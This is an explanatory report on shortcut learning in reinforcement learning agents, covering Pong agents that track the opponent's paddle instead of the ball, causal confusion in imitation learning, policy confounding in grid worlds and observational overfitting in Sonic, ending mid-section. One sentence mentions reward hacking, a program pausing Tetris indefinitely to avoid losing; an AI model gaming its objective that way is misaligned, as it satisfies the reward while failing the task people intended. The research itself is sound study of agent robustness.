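# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in reinforcement learning agents, and whether causal world models make them less brittle

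## Background: game-playing agents, shortcuts and world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, are among its most common tests, and agents outscore people on many of them. A high score shows that an agent has found a way to win, but not what it relies on to do so. Some agents rely on features of the screen that merely coincide with the right move, and they start losing when someone changes the game so that those features no longer coincide with it. One proposed solution is to give the agent a model of how the game works, especially what causes what.

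### How an agent learns to play

Pong is one of the simplest Atari games. The agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down against a left-hand paddle controlled by the game. Each side scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins. The final score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it lies between −21 and 21.

Play proceeds in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (the screen), picks an action (up, down or stay), and gets back a new observation and a reward, which in Atari is the change in the game's score. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. A good move may pay off only much later, so the agent aims at the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which every step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

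R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on.

Two algorithms recur in the experiments on shortcuts. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Deep Q-Network, or DQN. Its neural network takes in the screen and puts out one value for each available action. Training rests on a consistency condition: the value of the best possible play from here should equal the reward the action brings plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards,

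Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The algorithm adjusts the network to shrink the gap between the two sides. During training the agent mostly takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one. It writes every step into a replay memory, which in the 2013 experiments held the latest million frames, and trains on samples drawn at random from that store. DQN therefore learns partly from games that earlier versions of its policy played, and researchers call such methods off-policy.

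Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, has no such store. Its network puts out a probability for each action directly. In every round the agent plays for a fixed number of steps with its current policy. The algorithm then estimates the advantage Â of each action taken, meaning how much better things went than expected, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. A single lucky batch could overturn the whole policy, so PPO tracks the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

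min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â ).

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a successful action beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further gain in that round. The next round starts with fresh data from the updated policy, which makes PPO an on-policy method (*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2024).

An on-policy agent's actions determine what data it trains on, which matters for shortcuts. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the agent's best action is currently to move left, its training samples will come mostly from the left-hand side.

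### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of the experiments run on a software platform that *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced as a test for agents with no knowledge of any particular game. The platform gives the Atari games a common interface, so a researcher can train the same algorithm on each game.

A few conventions have grown up around it. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so agents usually receive the last four frames stacked together. They also act only on every fourth frame, and the environment repeats the chosen action in between. (Mnih and colleagues had to use every third frame in Space Invaders, where the lasers blink in such a rhythm that a skip of four made them invisible.)

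The third convention, sticky actions, adds randomness to the games. The original console had none, so the same sequence of button presses always led to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed that an algorithm could therefore score well by memory alone. Their algorithm, the Brute, stores the histories it has played through and repeats the best one found so far. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN. The researchers then made the environment ignore the agent's new choice with probability 0.25 at each step and repeat its previous action instead. When they trained both algorithms afresh with this change, the Brute scored 308 points and DQN scored 3,123.

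An agent's score for one game, or episode, is the plain sum of its rewards. Scores in different games have nothing in common, so researchers convert them into a human-normalised score, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) defines as

HNS = (A − R) / |H − R|,

where A is the agent's average score, R that of a policy pressing buttons at random, and H that of a human player. Random play gives 0 and human play gives 1. In the 2013 experiments DQN averaged 20 in Pong, random play −20.4 and the human −3, which works out at 40.4 / 17.4, or about 2.3. Had the human scored 15, the very same agent would stand at 1.1. The human figure in that study was a median after about two hours of practice, and *GDI* (2021) objects that baselines of this kind lie so far below the best players that claims of superhuman play mislead. A further difficulty arises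 once researchers alter a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) keeps the human score of the original game for every altered version, on the assumption that the changes hardly affect how hard the game is for a person.

The most important custom here is that researchers normally test an agent on the game it trained on. Mnih and colleagues evaluated their agents on the unmodified games, and Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, with no separate test, because this penalises agents whose play is unstable. But researchers cannot tell from such a score whether the agent would cope if the ball changed colour, so they have built collections of altered games, such as HackAtari, to test this.

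### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

The problem was already known in image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned position rather than shape. At least three features separated the stars from the moons in the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing the network on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which feature it uses.

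Real data contain misleading cues by accident. Networks that recognise cows can fail when a cow stands on a beach, since most cows in their training pictures stood on grass. A system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues warn that larger datasets rarely remove the problem. A standard Atari training run lasts 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, yet a misleading cue and the thing it accompanies may never appear separately in that time.

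In this report, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data that disappears when an outside intervention changes one of the two linked things. A shortcut is a way for an agent to choose actions that scores well in training because it relies on a spurious correlation. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly to include reward hacking, as when a program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. That failure comes from a flawed reward and is visible in the unchanged game, whereas a shortcut in the narrower sense can occur even when the reward is sensible and the agent plays excellently.

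### Seeing and doing

Whether a link is spurious depends on what would happen under a change from outside, and ordinary conditional probabilities do not express that. Take a small shop whose owner is in from nine in the morning until seven in the evening. She switches the lights on and unlocks the door when she arrives, and undoes both when she leaves. A passer-by who sees lit windows can count on an open door:

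P(door open | lights on) = 1.

Now an electrician wires the lights so that they burn day and night. The door is still open for ten hours in twenty-four, whatever the windows look like:

P(door open | do(lights on)) = 10/24 ≈ 0.42.

The expression do(X = x), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, denotes an intervention, in which somebody sets X to the value x from outside rather than observing that value. The rule "try the door when the lights are on" always worked before the lights were rewired, but fails every night afterward.

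A causal graph draws these relations as arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first from outside can change the second while the other variables in the graph stay fixed. The shop looks like this:

lights ← owner → door

An intervention on the lights deletes every arrow pointing into them and leaves the rest alone, so the door goes on following the owner. In symbols, with both sums running over "owner in" and "owner out":

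P(door | lights) = Σ P(door | owner) · P(owner | lights)

P(door | do(lights)) = Σ P(door | owner) · P(owner)

Only the last factor differs. Seeing the lights on is evidence that the owner is in, and switching them on is not.

Suppose instead that a light sensor controlled the lock, so that the graph was owner → lights → door. The passer-by would record the same mornings and evenings as before, but this time the rewired lights would keep the door open all night. To tell the two shops apart, someone would have to intervene on the lights or already know something about how shops work, because watching isn't enough.

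A game-playing agent chooses its own actions, and its random moves during training are small experiments on what those actions do. It can only observe much of the rest of the screen. In Pong, this includes the opponent's paddle, which moves with the ball, so an agent can easily learn to rely on it as a cue.

### World models, objects and causes

DQN and PPO are model-free: they learn values or action probabilities and make no forecast of the screen. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next observation or state, and usually the reward, from the present one and an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

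p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ),

where o is the observation, r the reward, a the action and s an internal summary of whatever matters for predicting the future. An agent with such a model can train in imagination, which means improving its policy on sequences that the model generates instead of on the real game. Zidan and colleagues note that many researchers now use "world model" more broadly, for general simulators that support causal inference and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. That usage builds in the very property whose presence is in doubt, so the narrow sense is the useful one here.

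An object-centric representation describes a scene as separate objects with properties, rather than as raw pixels or a single undivided code. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides a tool that produces such descriptions for Atari games. It lists each object's category, horizontal and vertical position, width, height and colour. In Pong, the objects are two paddles, a ball and two score displays. The tool finds them either by filtering the screen for known colours or by decoding the console's 128 bytes of memory. Programmers worked out both procedures for each game, so an agent that uses the tool has not discovered the objects for itself.

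A causal world model is a world model that also predicts correctly what follows an intervention, because it represents which variable drives which.

A model can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, a game might have a lever, a lamp and a gate. Pulling the lever lights the lamp at once and opens the gate one step later, while the lamp has no effect. A network that predicts the next frame from the whole current frame and the chosen action can predict this game without error by treating the lit lamp as the sign that the gate will open. The network is a world model, but it doesn't represent objects and it has the causes wrong. If a programmer lights the lamp without pulling the lever, the network will wrongly predict that the gate will open.

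A representation can be object-centric without predicting anything, such as a list of the lever, the lamp and the gate with their positions and colours. A policy that takes this list as input and walks forward whenever the lamp is lit has the same shortcut as one that takes pixels. Causal knowledge can also exist without representing objects or predicting the next frame. For example, the difficulty setting drives the speed of play, and not the reverse, and this remains true under intervention. A causal world model of the game would have to predict the next step and include the causal links lever → lamp and lever → gate, but it could do so with or without storing the scene as a list of objects.

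### Learning faster, predicting better, holding up under change

Studies of new agents and models nearly always report an improvement, and it is worth asking which of three questions the improvement answers.

Learning speed is an unreliable guide to an agent's final skill at the game it trained on, let alone at a different one. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms, including ACER, on 49 unchanged Atari games. Measured by average reward over the whole of training, which favours quick learners, PPO won 30 games and ACER 18. Measured by average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO 19.

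An agent can play well even when its world model predicts poorly. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) took five agents that had learned with the help of world models, froze those models, and trained new policies from scratch entirely inside them. In real Pong, the policy trained inside the DIAMOND agent's model scored −9.6, while the original agent had scored 19.7. For the STORM agent, the score fell from 18.7 to −21, the lowest possible. The study used only one training run per agent and never altered the game, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance. The lamp and gate example shows the converse danger, a model that predicts its training game perfectly for the wrong reason.

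One way to test whether an agent relies on shortcuts is to see if it keeps its score on a game variation, which is the training game altered in one respect. A zero-shot test, in which the agent gets no further training on the variation, exposes what the agent relied on before. An agent that recovers its score after retraining may have learned a new shortcut that happens to fit the altered game. Even in a zero-shot test, a lower score could simply mean that the altered game is harder. The most informative variations are therefore simplifications, on which people score at least as well as they did on the original game.

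## Why a perfect score in Pong can rest on the wrong cue

Pong is the best-documented case of a shortcut in a game-playing agent. Researchers have identified the rule that makes the shortcut possible, found the shortcut in a trained policy, and altered the game to see what happens without it.

### Two cues for one height

To return the ball, an agent has to move its paddle to the height at which the ball will arrive. It can do this by watching the ball, but it can also use the opponent's paddle as a cue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* explains that the opponent's paddle moves up whenever the ball is above it and down whenever the ball is below it. The paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so its height is a good estimate of the ball's height.

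Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how closely the height of the opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball in Pong. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation was 0.996, where 1 means that two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line.

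The correlation between the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle must sometimes fail, because the agent wins a point only when the opponent's paddle misses the ball. But by then the ball is at the far edge of the screen, and the position of the agent's own paddle no longer matters.

Now take two policies, one that reads the ball and one that reads the opponent's paddle. In ordinary Pong both could win 21 to 0. They would earn identical rewards, and since reward is all that training has to go on, nothing would push the second policy towards the first. (Real averages are often a little lower. In the experiments of Delfosse and colleagues they ran from 16.4 to 20.9, depending on the type of agent and the version of the game.) The causal graph has the same shape as the one for the shop with the lights:

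opponent's paddle ← ball → right move

### How the shortcut came to light

Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut with the Successive Concept Bottleneck agent (SCoBot), which they had designed to be readable. It receives a list of objects from the OCAtari tool instead of pixels. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and a small neural network learns through PPO to choose actions based on these relations. Another algorithm converts the network into a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about the relations, which a person can follow for any frame.

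In Pong, the questions were about the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly involved the ball's position. This was so strange that the researchers looked more closely at how the opponent moves, and only then noticed that it follows the ball.

The tree is a simplified copy of one kind of agent, so it is weak evidence about agents that play from pixels. To test those as well, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. Without retraining, SCoBots and pixel-based PPO agents dropped to about the level of random play, and DQN agents declined similarly. The ball was as visible as before. But the networks had never been given a screen without the left paddle, and networks can fail on unfamiliar images for many reasons.

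LazyEnemy is a cleaner test because the opponent's paddle stays on the screen and only stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report that PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 in that game but −12.6 when tested zero-shot on LazyEnemy. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game is no harder to learn. Random play scores −20.1 on LazyEnemy, so the agents that failed may still have been using the ball to some extent.

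The SCoBot researchers also removed the opponent from the object list, along with several properties they considered irrelevant, and trained agents on what remained. These agents averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for agents with the full list, and could also play when the opponent was invisible, so they didn't need to track the opponent's paddle. But this fix required a person who already knew which object was misleading.

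Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the possibility. It used a home-made version of Pong with two kinds of opponent. One followed the ball at all times, while the other moved at random whenever the ball was heading away from it. Agents did markedly better against the first, often reaching 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training, even though an opponent always near the ball ought to be harder to beat. The paper suggested that these agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position and would probably generalise poorly. Another possible explanation is that a fully predictable opponent is easier to beat with a fixed trick.

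Agents do find such tricks. Weitkamp et al. (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, describe an agent that averaged 21.00 by playing nearly the same round repeatedly. It hit the ball upwards, so that it bounced off the wall and down past the opponent, then retreated to the lower right corner. A weaker agent in the study, averaging 14.99, followed the ball at every step. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) likewise found a strong Pong agent that hardly responded to the approaching ball, and attributed this to the game's determinism. Sticky actions, which were switched on for the SCoBots, make a memorised routine less reliable, but they don't affect the paddle cue, because the opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does.

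### A worked example

An agent can use both cues in the statistically best way and still fail when the opponent stops moving. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the height of the agent's paddle, which is 16 pixels, as in the real game.

Let h be the height at which the ball will arrive. The agent has two readings of it. The reading B comes from the ball and has an error variance of 16, so it is typically off by 4 pixels. The reading P comes from the opponent's paddle and has an error variance of 4, so it is typically off by 2. The errors are independent and average zero. The agent aims at a weighted mean of the two,

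aim = w·B + (1 − w)·P,

whose error variance is

16w² + 4(1 − w)².

The derivative, 32w − 8(1 − w), is zero at w = 0.2, so the best weights are 0.2 for the ball and 0.8 for the paddle, in inverse proportion to the variances. With these weights, the error variance is 3.2, lower than that of either reading alone.

The agent reaches the ball if its aim is off by no more than 8 pixels, half the height of its paddle. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a policy that uses only the ball misses about one shot in 22, and the weighted policy misses fewer than one in 100,000. The reward therefore favors relying on the opponent's paddle, because an agent that starts out using only the ball will score better once it does so.

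Now somebody freezes the opponent's paddle at 120 while the ball arrives at 40. Even if the agent reads the ball perfectly, it aims at

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 120 = 104

and misses by 64 pixels, or four times the height of its paddle. From now on it will catch only balls that happen to arrive within 10 pixels of the frozen paddle. A much smaller weight on the paddle would not have saved the shot either. With a weight of 0.2 the agent would aim at 56 and miss by 16 pixels, still twice what it can afford.

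The weights were optimal as long as the opponent's paddle followed the ball. Freezing the paddle is an intervention that removes the causal arrow from ball to paddle, so P no longer carries any information about h. A real network doesn't have such a neat pair of weights, but the arithmetic shows that an agent can fail on LazyEnemy without ignoring the ball. This would also fit the importance maps of failing agents, which highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

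### Why one cue wins over another

The example rests on the assumption that the opponent's paddle gives a cleaner reading than the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may be more reliable because the game draws the ball with a flicker, but they did not test this. The explanation also fits poorly with the SCoBots, whose object positions came from the console's memory, not the screen.

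Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) give a more general account, from research on image classifiers, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish between a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data in which two hidden quantities each pointed to the correct class with a known probability. They mixed both into a list of 100 input numbers and scaled up the contribution of one to make it more available. Then they compared how heavily a trained network relied on each cue with how heavily the statistically optimal classifier would.

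When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it more than the other cue even when it was right less often. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed relatively little of it, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to cause it.

Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for how the two properties trade off. It applies to a very wide network with one hidden layer of a common nonlinear type (ReLU), and it depends on several approximations. Such a network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

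a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is a cue's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The worse cue therefore wins as soon as its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the better one.

In images, size has a similar effect to amplification. The researchers trained a standard image network on scenes with a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and the network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when the smaller shape's colour was more reliable. The same bias might affect agents playing Pong, where the opponent's paddle covers many more pixels than the ball, but this experiment did not test them.

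Lu and colleagues provide some indirect support. In the world models of their five Pong agents, they saw balls that vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and they suspected that the ball was contributing too little to the training signal. A model that learns by reproducing whole images is penalized very little for getting a few pixels wrong. They therefore added a penalty for errors in the ball's region, averaged over that region so that its small size no longer mattered. Policies trained inside the corrected models scored between 5.8 and 12.0 points higher in ordinary Pong for four of the five models, although the best of them still averaged only −1.0. However, DQN and PPO do not learn by reproducing images, so the same mechanism may not apply to them.

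Another possible factor is that networks tend to learn simple functions. Hermann and colleagues review earlier experiments in which networks relied on a cue with a linear relation to the answer, even though a cue with a more complicated relation would have predicted it better. In Pong, the opponent's paddle always moves within the same narrow column, so a network could read its height from one strip of the screen, while the ball can be anywhere. This might make the paddle easier to learn, but nobody has shown that it does.

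The strength of the correlation probably matters as well. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the true label, and a correlation of 0.996 is nearly perfect. According to the same study, its measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. This could happen with a Pong agent that has both a misleading cue and a favourite shot.

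The experiments on availability all used classifiers, so applying their results to Pong agents is conjecture. The SCoBots also cast doubt on it, because they learned the shortcut even though neither size nor screen position gave the opponent's paddle an advantage. Their input lists both the ball and the paddle as entries, and a ready-made formula supplies the vertical distance to each. When two cues agree this closely, small accidents of training may be enough to determine which one an agent learns. A direct test for agents that play from pixels would be to train new ones with a larger ball and see whether their performance drops less on LazyEnemy.

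### Causal confusion in copied policies

A similar failure occurs in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that giving such a network more information can make its policy worse.

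"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" opens with the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network trains on the full view from the driver's seat, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, which is nearly always correct in the recordings because braking lasts for many frames. On the road, this network drives badly because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so it can't prompt the network to start braking.

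To reproduce the problem in games, de Haan and colleagues took recordings of expert PPO agents playing Pong, Enduro and UpNDown and added a small number in the corner of the screen that indicated the previous action. Suppose the expert repeats its previous action in nine frames out of ten. A clone trained to imitate the expert can then be right 90% of the time on the recordings by copying the number, without using the ball's position. When the clone plays the game itself, the number shows the clone's own last action, so copying it makes the clone repeat its first move forever.

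In Pong, the clones that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better on recordings they had not trained on, yet scored lower when they played. The game was the same and the number was still on the screen. The only difference was that the clones, rather than the expert, were choosing the actions. De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where nobody had planted a misleading cue. Networks that saw the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than networks that did not, but when they drove, they covered about 145 units of distance, compared with 269, and had nearly twice as many collisions.

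The strength of a correlation is not enough to identify a spurious input. In MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to rock its way up a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shared with the expert's action. The two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.654, so discarding the input that shared the least information would have removed a real cause.

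Their remedy is to intervene, in three steps:

1. A separate network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, 30 in the case of Pong. Ideally each number describes one independent aspect of the scene.
2. A single policy network trains on the recordings while random subsets of these numbers are blanked out. It also receives the mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which numbers it can see. In effect it learns a separate policy for every possible set of causes, of which there are 2³⁰, or about a billion.
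3. The agent plays whole games with different masks and records the score for each. A linear regression estimates how much each number adds to the score, and the search moves towards masks that do well. Because the regression treats the numbers as separate contributions, it needs to estimate only 30 weights and not a billion scores.

In Pong and UpNDown, the method matched clones trained on compressed images without the printed number, and in Enduro it clearly outperformed the confused clones. In Pong, it treated the number as irrelevant and kept the ball and the paddles. A variant that queried the expert instead of playing for a score did not work on the Atari games. The method also depends on its first step succeeding. Its results in MountainCar were worse when the inputs were deliberately scrambled so that each one mixed several aspects of the scene.

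Later methods find the irrelevant inputs in other ways. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies only the starting state of each episode, so it needs neither an expert to question nor a score. The paper tests this on two simple control tasks, CartPole and Reacher. Other researchers record where people look while they play. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), gaze data improved on plain cloning by 571% when the previous action was drawn on the Atari screen. A more recent gaze method, *GABRIL* (2025), is not designed for misleading cues that come from the past rather than from part of the screen.

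The remedy of de Haan and colleagues probably would not stop an agent from relying on the opponent's paddle. It selects masks by their score in the ordinary game, where a policy scores equally well whether or not it uses that paddle. Their expert was itself a PPO agent, and if it relied on the opponent's paddle, then the paddle was a real cause of its actions and a faithful clone ought to copy that reliance. Mistaken reliance on the brake light is easier to detect, because a learner that drives for itself soon finds that waiting for the light does not stop the car. A Pong agent, however, can play millions of frames without once seeing the opponent's paddle stand still as the ball approaches.

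## How an agent's habits create false correlations, and what wider experience does about them

In Pong, the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is built into the game's program. An agent can also create misleading links through its own behavior. Once it has settled on one way of playing, it sees only the situations that result. In those situations, two things may always occur together, even though they wouldn't if the agent acted differently. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee along a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee by way of the printer room and comes back with a copy.

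The obvious remedy is to give the agent wider experience, which requires no causal model. This can work very well, but only if the experience includes cases where the misleading cue or the real one appears without the other.

### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues' main example is a small grid world. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then has to walk to the far right and enter the goal of the same colour. It receives +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. It always sees where it is and can remember earlier observations.

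The agent does not always have to keep the signal in memory all the way. Suppose it has found a shortest route for each colour, going up first after a green signal and down first after a purple one. If the two routes never share a cell, an agent on the upper route must have seen green. Its location now stands in for the signal, so the agent can choose every later move from its location alone and do just as well.

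To test agents trained in this maze, the researchers put ice in the middle of it. The ice makes the agent slip from the upper cell to the lower one, or the other way round. An agent that saw green may now find itself on the lower route, where it has only ever been after seeing purple. It could have walked there in the original maze too, but it had stopped doing so. If both signals are equally common,

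P(signal was green | agent on upper route) = 1

P(signal was green | do(agent on upper route)) = 1/2.

The causal graph is

signal → first move → later locations

and the first arrow exists only because the agent's policy ties its first move to the signal. The ice sets the location from outside, which cuts the connection.

### Representations that work on one route only

A policy network need not use everything it receives. Suau and colleagues describe what it keeps as a state representation Φ, a function that reduces the full state s to some of its variables. In the T-Maze, the full state is the whole history of signals, locations and actions. A representation is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and their own next values, in every state and for every action:

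R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

Σ T(s′ | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a).

T is the probability of moving from one state to another, and the sum runs over all next states that have the same representation under Φ. A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any of its variables would break these conditions. In the T-Maze, the minimal representation is the initial signal and the current location.

A π-Markov representation must meet the same two conditions only in the states that the policy π visits and for the actions it takes there. From the second step on, location alone is enough for the agent with two separate routes. Even an empty representation is π-Markov for an agent that never moves, because nothing the agent experiences varies.

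A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some states and some action, at least one of these holds:

Rπ(Φ(s), a) ≠ Rπ(do(Φ(s)), a)

Prπ(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Prπ(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

The left-hand sides describe what happens while the agent follows its policy. The right-hand sides describe what happens when someone sets the variables in Φ from outside, and they count every state with those values, including states the policy never visits. The T-Maze agent always receives a reward of +1 when it reaches the green goal by following its policy, but an agent placed there receives +1 or −1, depending on a signal that Φ leaves out.

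Theorem 1 of *Bad Habits* connects these definitions. Let F* be the variables in a minimal representation and Fπ those in a π-Markov representation Φπ. Then

Fπ ⊂ F* for some state ⇒ π confounds Φπ.

If an agent's policy π lets it manage with less information than the task generally requires, then π confounds the reduced representation Φπ. The proof is by contradiction. If π did not confound Φπ, predictions from Φπ would also hold under intervention, and so in every state with the same values of its variables. Φπ would then be a Markov representation with fewer variables than a minimal one, which is impossible.

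The theorem shows that representations of this kind fail when the agent leaves its usual route. It does not show whether a neural network will learn them, which has to be tested by experiment.

### How PPO and DQN fared

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in three grid worlds, with ten random seeds each, and repeatedly tested them zero-shot on altered versions.

The second grid world, Key2Door, is a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent's current observation doesn't show whether it has picked up the key, so it has to remember. In training the agent starts at the left, so it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts next to the door without the key. In the third grid world, Diversion, the agent can see its column and row, which is all the information it needs. Its best route in training stays in the top row,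 so it can learn to ignore the row. In the test, a sign forces it down to the bottom row.

In all three worlds, PPO's test return rose at first and then fell as the agent committed to one route. The researchers also looked inside the T-Maze agents. They gave the network the same remembered observations twice, the second time with the colour of the signal swapped, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap made a large difference in the top right of the maze. After 100,000 steps it mattered only at the start. The agent had learned to use the signal and then unlearned it. (An agent that stores a separate table entry for every state would be safe from this, because what it learns about one state cannot overwrite what it knows about another.)

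DQN agents that could store 100,000 experiences kept performing optimally in both the training and test versions long after they had settled on a best route. When they could store only 10,000, their test return in the T-Maze fell as well. The store discards its oldest entries first, so a small one soon contains only recent runs that are nearly alike.

Random actions also helped in some cases. When the environment replaced 20% of PPO's actions with random ones, PPO's test return no longer declined in the T-Maze and improved in Diversion. This didn't work in Key2Door, and a calculation in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggests why. In a slightly different version of the corridor, an agent that makes the best move 80% of the time is without the key on only 0.3% of its visits to the cell beside the door. At 90%, the figure rounds to zero. Small random deviations can push an agent from one row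 to another, but they almost never bring it to the door without the key.

The researchers built these worlds to expose the effect, and they make no claim about how strong it is in realistic settings.

### Memorised moves, timers and scoreboards

Signs of the same problem had appeared earlier in larger games. If a game contains no randomness and the agent always plays the same way, the time elapsed determines everything on the screen. Suau and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid world that has a visible clock. An agent that always takes the same path can choose each move by the clock and ignore its own position. The clock is useless to any agent that varies its path, so no minimal representation includes it. An agent's habits can therefore add irrelevant variables to its representation as well as remove necessary ones.

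The Brute, the memorising algorithm that Machado and colleagues ran on Atari games, is the extreme case of an agent that depends on a fixed sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues also reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone, who compared two versions of an agent on 61 Atari games. The version that memorised action sequences did much worse once the games contained mild randomness. The other version, trained with random disturbances, scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better in the noisy ones.

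Sticky actions have since become a common default. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, found that they typically lowered the scores of both DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow still outscored DQN. This comparison covers only the games the agents were training on.

Besides memorising moves, an agent may rely on parts of the screen that merely correlate with its progress. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports this in agents trained on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and rewarded for moving right. Importance maps highlighted the timer in the corner and background objects such as clouds, which drift backwards as Sonic advances.

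To test how much information the scoreboard carried, the researchers trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached the training target of 5,000 points. They then trained agents on the normal screen with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, and tested them on 11 unseen levels without further training. With one type of network, these agents averaged 1,141 points, compared with 1,052 for agents trained with the scoreboard visible. With another, they averaged 1,250, compared with 1,130. The gains were modest, at about 10%, but they were two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

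Song and colleagues call the general problem observational overfitting. In their model, the agent observes

h( f(s), g(s) ),

where f turns the true state s into features that keep their meaning in every level, g turns it into features whose meaning changes from level to level, and h combines the two. They studied a linear version, in which the right action can be calculated exactly from either set of features. In a single training level, every policy of the form

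action = α · (action computed from f) + (1 − α) · (action computed from g)

then does equally well, whatever the value of α. In a new level, the second term gives wrong answers. For a one-step version of this problem, the researchers proved that ordinary gradient descent cannot remove the second term. In experiments with the full version, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

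Adding more linear layers to the network narrowed the gap. The extra layers changed only the course of training, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. Hermann and colleagues found that image classifiers relied more on easily available cues as they became deeper, but those classifiers gained nonlinear layers, so the two results do not conflict.

### Can the advantage function break a habit?

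Suau's later paper argues that the advantage, which PPO uses to adjust the probabilities of actions, already counteracts policy confounding. It is the action's value Q minus the average value V of the agent's situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

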